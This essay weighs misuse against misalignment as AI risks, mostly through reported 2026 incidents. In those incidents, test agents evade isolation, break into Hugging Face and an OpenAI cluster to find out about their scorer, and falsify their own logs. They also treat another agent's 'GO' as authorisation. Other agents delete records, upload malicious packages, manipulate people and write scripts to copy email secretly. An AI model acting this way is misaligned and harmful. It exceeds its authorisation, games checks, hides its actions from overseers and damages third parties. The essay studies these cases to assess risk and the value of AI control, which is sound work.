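Recent cases support each side of this argument. The operation linked to Russia used agents to notice when security software detected its programs and rebuild them until it no longer did. Anthropic thinks this could, at least in theory, let attackers adapt faster than defenders. However, sceptics quoted by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. That is mildly reassuring, but a few weeks or months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Ball also thought Mythos was still well ahead at finding unknown flaws, the ability that caused most of the alarm.

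Kapoor and Narayanan also argued against the limits on releasing models that Thompson had in mind, because anyone can soon get similar abilities from open models, which they put only months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic's experience partly supports their argument. In May 2026 it banned a platform that resold access to virologists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The operator returned within days, and used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. But Anthropic's safeguards restricted another researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, to its weakest models, which it estimated gave only limited help. Restrictions that some people get around can still reduce how much models help with dangerous work for a time, which is useful if defenders use that time to prepare.

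Kapoor and Narayanan now count practical skill, along with materials and equipment, among the obstacles to biological attacks. The laboratory trial supports their view about skill, at least for 2025 models.

Resolving the dispute over the balance between attack and defence may not settle whether misuse or misalignment ranks first. The balance has a large effect on how dangerous agents are but a smaller one on the ranking, because better defences would lower both *a* and *m*. For example, well-maintained software makes a hospital harder to break into whether a criminal sent the agent or the agent acted on its own. Defences that depend on human motives, such as the threat of prison, are an exception because they work only against misuse.

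### An agent that exceeds its orders

Comparing *a* with *m* also assumes that every catastrophe belongs under one heading or the other. Agents make catastrophes harder to classify this way. Suppose a criminal orders an agent to steal a customer database from a retailer. The agent finds that the retailer rents its computers from a hosting company, and it takes control of that company's whole system to reach the database. The system crashes, and a hospital that the criminal has never heard of, which uses the same company, loses its patient records.

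The theft is plainly misuse. The harm to the hospital does not fit the definition of misuse given so far, because the criminal did not mean to hurt any patients. It does not fit the definition of misalignment either, because an ill-intentioned person was directing the AI. Calling it an accident seems odd if the agent had information that the hospital would be harmed and went ahead anyway.

The harm can reasonably be classified as misuse, on the grounds that it would not have happened without the criminal and that people who release a dangerous agent are responsible for what it does. It can also reasonably be classified as misalignment, on the grounds that the agent did something nobody had asked for and might have done the same while carrying out a lawful task for the retailer. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 describes a milder case, in which Claude carried out an attack but also failed its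 operators by inventing results, which happened to protect the victims.

The choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe that attackers intend (*u*) is 1%, the risk of one caused by an agent with no attacker involved (*g*) is 0.8%, and the risk of a mixed case like the hospital's, but on a catastrophic scale (*x*), is 0.5%.

| Treatment of mixed cases | Misuse | Misalignment | First |
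|---|---|---|---|
| Count as misuse | 1.5% | 0.8% | Misuse |
| Count as misalignment | 1.0% | 1.3% | Misalignment |
| Count under both | 1.5% | 1.3% | Misuse |

The total risk is 2.3% in every row, but two analysts who agreed on all three numbers could still publish opposite rankings. This can happen whenever *x* is larger than the difference between *u* and *g*. With chatbots, *x* was probably tiny, because a chatbot that only gives advice has little chance to exceed its orders. *x* grows as attackers leave more decisions to agents.

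If the ranking is meant to guide spending, it makes the most sense to count the mixed cases under both headings. Stopping the criminal would have saved the hospital, and so would an agent that kept to its orders. Perfect protection against misuse would remove *u* + *x*, and perfect alignment would remove *g* + *x*. Since both include *x*, the order depends only on whether *u* or *g* is larger, however the mixed cases are labelled. The two figures in the row add up to more than the total risk, so they aren't separate shares of it. Real protections are also imperfect, and one may be much better than the other at preventing mixed cases.

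Misuse can be just as hard to separate from accidents, because an AI company often cannot tell what its users intend. The bird flu researcher's results might help someone to identify a dangerous strain early or to create one. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm, and notes that many in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme believed they were doing ordinary or defensive research. The same help from an AI could lead to an accident, if an altered virus escaped from such a laboratory, or to misuse, if a government released the virus on purpose.

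A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards, and had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that compiles files on individuals. The system runs on the government's own computers with other AI models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. Such surveillance would be misuse in Amodei's scheme and a systemic risk in Narayanan and Kapoor's.

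## July to December 2026: AI agents break into systems without a malicious user

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on practice software, and they broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass the test. The attack and similar cases are the first substantial evidence from real systems about *m*, the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment once capable agents arrive.

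### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent receives software with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not switched on all the protections that its customers' versions have, because it runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

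Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow the attack. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this and estimate that it affects 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700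 of them joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to obtain the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. After reading a published paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face largely because its systems might contain information about the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

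Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act. Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. These reasons were among the most common, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
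| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers are rough. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for their analysis. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it.

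The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself, which OpenAI discovered on 19 July. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), citing a lawsuit by the state of California, reports that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage. This was a serious burden for one company but far from a catastrophe.

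### More cases by November

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four cases, which Anthropic disclosed between July and September, in which its models mistakenly had internet access during cybersecurity tests. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system after trying and failing to abort. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.

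In August, the UK AI Security Institute found that models in its tests had used social engineering (manipulating people) to get the results they were seeking. It recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These are totals rather than rates, so they do not show how often either model behaves this way.

Google's Gemini agents also played a part in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. The description is too brief to show whether a person started the attempt, so the case is weak evidence that agents do this on their own.

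*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure policy in September. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By 26 September, the company had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges at least 80 losses of control in internal tests, of which OpenAI had made 27 public.

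The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. The increase is small, and such counts depend partly on how hard people look. The Hugging Face attack probably made people more likely to report what their agents did.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts meant to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after its context, the working record it draws on, was reset. OpenAI says it suspects, but is not certain, that this was a side effect of training its models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI reads.

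### Aims that grew out of a task

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic cases described here is misuse, because nobody who ran the agents wanted to harm the people affected. OpenAI did tell its agents to hack, but only the practice software.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the information they needed to avoid the harm, so the attack was not simply a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense either. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. Opus 4.7's attack on the wrong business may be closer to a mistake, if the model mistook the real company for the fictional one.

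The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued aims that grew out of their assigned tasks. An agent that needed a passing score looked for information about the scorer, and then for access to computers that might contain that information. This does not show that the agents had a lasting wish for power, and some of their behaviour suggests that they did not. Several gave up their own chance of passing, or ended their runs early, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. An agent mainly concerned with its own survival would have had little reason to do this.

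However, the agents' aims did spread beyond their tasks. Two thirds of the sampled agents gave a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials as a reason to join. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and looked for access that might be useful to the group, which they sometimes called a "swarm". This is roughly what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The incident is better evidence than a staged test because the agents attacked real systems, but it is not enough to establish the thesis, since it is only one incident and most of the agents were copies of a single model.

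The argument for ranking misuse first relies on AI having no goals of its own. The July attack is a problem for that premise because no developer or user intended the agents to work for a swarm or collect another company's credentials. A defender could narrow the premise to final goals and point out that the agents ultimately sought a test score because people had set them a test. The narrower premise fits the evidence, but it is too weak to show that the risk from misalignment is about zero, which the argument requires.

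The email case from November fits this account less well because it is unclear what task the agent's scripts could have served. If OpenAI's guess is right, training meant to make its models safer produced behaviour that resembles spying. An aim with no obvious connection to the task would be harder to anticipate than cheating on a test. However, a single agent that never ran its scripts is weak evidence of such an aim.

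None of this provides an estimate of *m*. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have caused more severe harm in other circumstances, or whether their behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Hundreds of agents went ahead with breaking into a company for a test score, but this does not show that they would have done so if people's lives had been at stake.

### Misalignment or negligence

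At a conference in November, Stuart Russell called the Hugging Face attack a significant loss of control. He explained that OpenAI had asked the agents to do well in an exam, and they went to steal information from another company because that seemed a way to do well. This explanation resembles his 2019 example of a coffee robot. He warned that similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

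A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July case partly fits this definition. OpenAI had failed to constrain its agents, but Hugging Face shut them out within days, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs once it detected the activity on its own network. For most of the attack, the people who could have stopped the agents did not know it was happening.

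Safety researchers can point to evidence that training made the problem worse. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. If companies reward agents for results, and cheating produces them, more capable agents may learn to cheat in more damaging ways.

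Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests. The agents' written reasons concerned the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring, but a method that fools a scorer might also fool a person who reads the same record.

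Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The July attack makes one part of such a forecast more credible, because the agents knowingly exceeded their orders, but the probability can't be calculated from it.

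Many people who work in computer security blame the companies instead. They think OpenAI neglected basic precautions and don't see the attack as a milestone in hacking. OpenAI's own account gives them plenty of support. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not hear about it. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

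Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. California alleges in its lawsuit that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that OpenAI took the activity for part of the test. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety in CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. OpenAI has called the attack unprecedented and emphasised the skill it involved, a description that serves the company's interests because others say it should have foreseen the attack.

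Bruce Schneier, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, compared the companies to dog owners. "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue,'" he told the Daily Caller News Foundation. "It's your dog." This is a sensible rule for deciding who should pay, but an owner can be entirely to blame for a bite and still have a dangerous dog. The Hugging Face break-in probably required both misaligned agents and the negligence that let them continue.

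The choice between these explanations affects how people classify the harm. Someone who emphasises OpenAI's carelessness could count the attack as an accident, while someone who emphasises the agents' decision to exceed their orders would call it misalignment, and neither would call it misuse. A person who denies that AI has goals of its own can therefore deny that the case is misalignment, but then has to count it as an accident. To rank misuse above every other source of harm, that person must also explain why such accidents will stay small.

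### Machines that extend a plot

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a computer science student at Oxford, offer an explanation closer to the old tool view in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026), published in the magazine Noema. They argue that the usual fear of rogue AI contains a contradiction, because it assumes a machine with enough general intelligence to overcome every real-world obstacle but not enough to notice that following its instructions literally would be absurd.

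Archer and Suhendra begin with chess programs, which can beat anyone but don't evaluate whether a game is worth winning, because every situation they will meet is already a position on the board. People keep meeting situations that nobody planned for. When they fail repeatedly, they can ask whether the obstacle is merely technical or whether the plan itself no longer makes sense. Archer and Suhendra think this ability is part of what makes intelligence general, and also what makes people responsible for their plans.

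They argue that language models lack it. They call the models "plot extenders" because they continue a story begun in their earlier context. A model can treat a setback as another problem to solve within the story, but it cannot find the story incoherent and reconsider it. Giving the model a body or tools would not by itself change this. On their account, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reached the limits of their generality and had not rebelled.

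Some details of the July attack fit this well. The agents already had the flags, but continued for days to try to solve a problem that did not exist. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised anything. One could easily describe the first agent as continuing a story in which a subordinate carries out an order.

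Other details fit the theory less well. A few agents called the group's actions unethical and refused to take part. Some objected to particular tactics, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these agents were extending a different plot, in which a conscientious worker refuses. But if both obedience and refusal count as extending a plot, it is hard to think of any behaviour that would count against the theory.

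The contradiction also depends on an AI being general in every respect. An AI could be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at questioning its instructions, and that combination was enough to harm Hugging Face. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems pose risks, though they do not regard them as rogue. Their essay is a good defence of the idea that AI has no goals of its own in a rich, human sense, but it gives no reason to put misuse first, because an unreflective agent can cause a disaster that nobody intends.

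### What Kapoor and Narayanan say they got wrong

On 14 September, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan responded with an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI didn't take adequate precautions, and with the safety researchers that preventing further incidents is urgent. They want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do.

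They also acknowledge that in April 2025 they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, as opposed to after widespread deployment. This matters for their argument about slow adoption, because Hugging Face had never adopted OpenAI's research model. Slow adoption does much less to protect people from a developer's experiments than from their own use of AI.

Second, they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their systems. They also say they underplayed "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be much better at some things than others, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. An AI's overall progress is therefore a poor guide to when a particular danger will arrive.

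Kapoor and Narayanan think many of their distinctive claims have held up. The most important here is what they call the continuity hypothesis. The behaviour of "rogue" agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was relatively small. If dangers grow gradually and visibly, society has a chance to respond before they become catastrophic.

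The July attack is reasonable evidence for this. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, disclosed it on 16 July, and within weeks outside researchers were reading the agents' reasoning. But this evidence is subject to selection bias, because people can only study the incidents they discover. The two "critical" cases that OpenAI disclosed in October had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months. An agent that had done serious damage and concealed it well would be stronger evidence against the continuity hypothesis, but the better the concealment, the less likely investigators are to find it.

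A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and treat whether companies will change as a test of how useful their framework is. The early evidence is mixed. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and paused some training, and says this delayed its research at significant cost. But California alleges that a later pause, announced on 25 September after another agent escaped during training, lasted only five days.

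### Control before alignment

Even when an agent's user means well, Kapoor and Narayanan put AI control, meaning safeguards outside the model, ahead of alignment. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to achieve more than one spent on alignment, because companies have neglected control techniques that already exist. They say known techniques would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

A simple model helps to explain the choice. Suppose a company runs *n* agents, each agent attempts an attack with probability *q*, and the company's safeguards fail to stop an attempt with probability *f*. The expected number of successful attacks is

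*n* × *q* × *f*.

With 20,000 agents, a *q* of 1% and an *f* of 10%, this comes to 20. Halving either *q* through better alignment or *f* through better control reduces this to 10, so the company should start with whichever is cheaper to halve.

OpenAI's tests after the incident suggest that measures outside the model can achieve a lot with little effort. When OpenAI gave a model the same instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, its tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This strongly supports Kapoor and Narayanan, but it also shows that the boundary between their two categories is blurred, because instructions come from outside the model but work by changing what it tries to do.

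The model above also treats every attempt as separate, but in July the agents shared their discoveries, so a single success could open the way for hundreds of others. And *f* will change as agents improve. The agents that worked on falsifying their own records were trying to defeat a safeguard, and more capable agents might succeed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that control is not a solved problem and that methods adequate today will fail without further investment. They ask for research into better methods, tools that companies can readily use, and changes inside companies so that people use them. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace.

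They differ most from safety researchers such as Hubinger in that optimism. If control keeps pace, companies can tolerate some misalignment in their agents indefinitely. Otherwise, they will need agents that do not try to escape, and there will be little time left to work out how to build them. Because alignment research, unlike a monitoring system, may take many years to produce anything useful, a company has some reason to fund it even if control is the better use of the next dollar.

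Kapoor and Narayanan add that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users. This is clearest for open models, because a criminal can remove their safeguards and has no reason to add new ones. The claim is too strong for models that companies run on their own computers, since Anthropic has detected attackers and banned their accounts. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience and on defences where attacks take place to deal with the remaining misuse.

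Better defences lower *m* as well as *a*, the chance of a catastrophe from misuse once agents arrive, but spending on control lowers *m* and has little effect on *a*. Successful control would therefore make misuse look larger relative to misalignment, as would an agreement not to build agents.

### The predictions of April 2025

The attack also bears on the two predictions Kapoor and Narayanan made in 2025. One was that agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a single objective would prove more ineffective than dangerous. In one sense the agents in July were very ineffective, since they worked for days on a problem they did not have, got in one another's way, and gained nothing. But they did break into Hugging Face, so being ineffective at their own task did not make them harmless.

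The attack is still not the clearest possible counterexample to the prediction. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning, but on many kinds of task, so it is debatable whether the research model was maximising a single objective in the prediction's sense. The damage was also limited. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product that people find useful, but it played only a small part in the attack and was running without its usual safeguards. The prediction still holds literally, but it is less reassuring than it seemed, because an agent can be dangerous without performing its intended tasks well.

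Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that market forces would be the main reason people stay in control. The July attack happened where the market has least influence. OpenAI was testing a research model that no customer was using, and the attack harmed a different company, Hugging Face, which could not punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription. By conceding that they trusted companies too much and calling for legal liability, Kapoor and Narayanan in effect accept that the market needs more help than they had expected.

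Products that people buy provide a better test. The Daily Caller News Foundation describes complaints by Meta employees about Muse, the company's agent, which reminded one of them to answer a private message that the employee had not given it permission to read. Meta called such cases isolated. NewCore, which sells security for AI agents and so has an interest in the subject, said that two of xAI's Grok agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into its employees' applications. One owner had told an agent four times not to act on its own. The agents did not obtain any employee data.

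Some customers are responding as predicted. Several American banks are reportedly restricting what their own agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. If companies such as Meta and xAI lose business to more careful rivals, the prediction will look right about consumer products. It still wouldn't cover third parties such as Hugging Face, which only courts or regulators can protect if the companies do not.

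### A view that plans for agents

Until recently, Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that agents would be able to work alone for long, though they never claimed that AI could not have goals of its own. In November 2025 they agreed with the team behind *AI 2027* that AI would lack long-run autonomy until strong AGI was close. Eight months later, some of the ExploitGym agents ran for several days, divided up work among hundreds of others and attacked a company. They were hardly strong AGI, given how badly they misunderstood their own test. They look more like the uneven agents that could make the ranking fail early, which are dangerous in one field but still worse than people in many others.

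A plan for controlling autonomous agents has to allow for their arrival. Kapoor and Narayanan now doubt that such agents will become too capable for the controls, and that losing control of one would be a catastrophe in itself. They think safety researchers assume an endless list of disasters that rogue agents could cause, and they would rather identify specific dangers and defend against each. They are therefore arguing for a low *m* in the formula, rather than a low *p*, the chance that capable agents arrive.

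Their best reason for a low *m* is that hacking is unusual, because an agent can do all of it alone. A biological attack still requires someone to handle the materials, which a terrorist can do but a misaligned agent can't without a robot or a person. For biological catastrophes, this is a much better argument for ranking misuse above misalignment than the general claim that AI is a tool.

This argument assumes that an agent could not persuade anyone to help. An agent might pay a contractor who did not know what the work was for, or deceive a laboratory worker. This possibility should be taken seriously because the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in which a model used social engineering. However, getting a person to give up information is very different from getting one to grow a pathogen, and none of the 2026 incidents shows an agent doing the latter.
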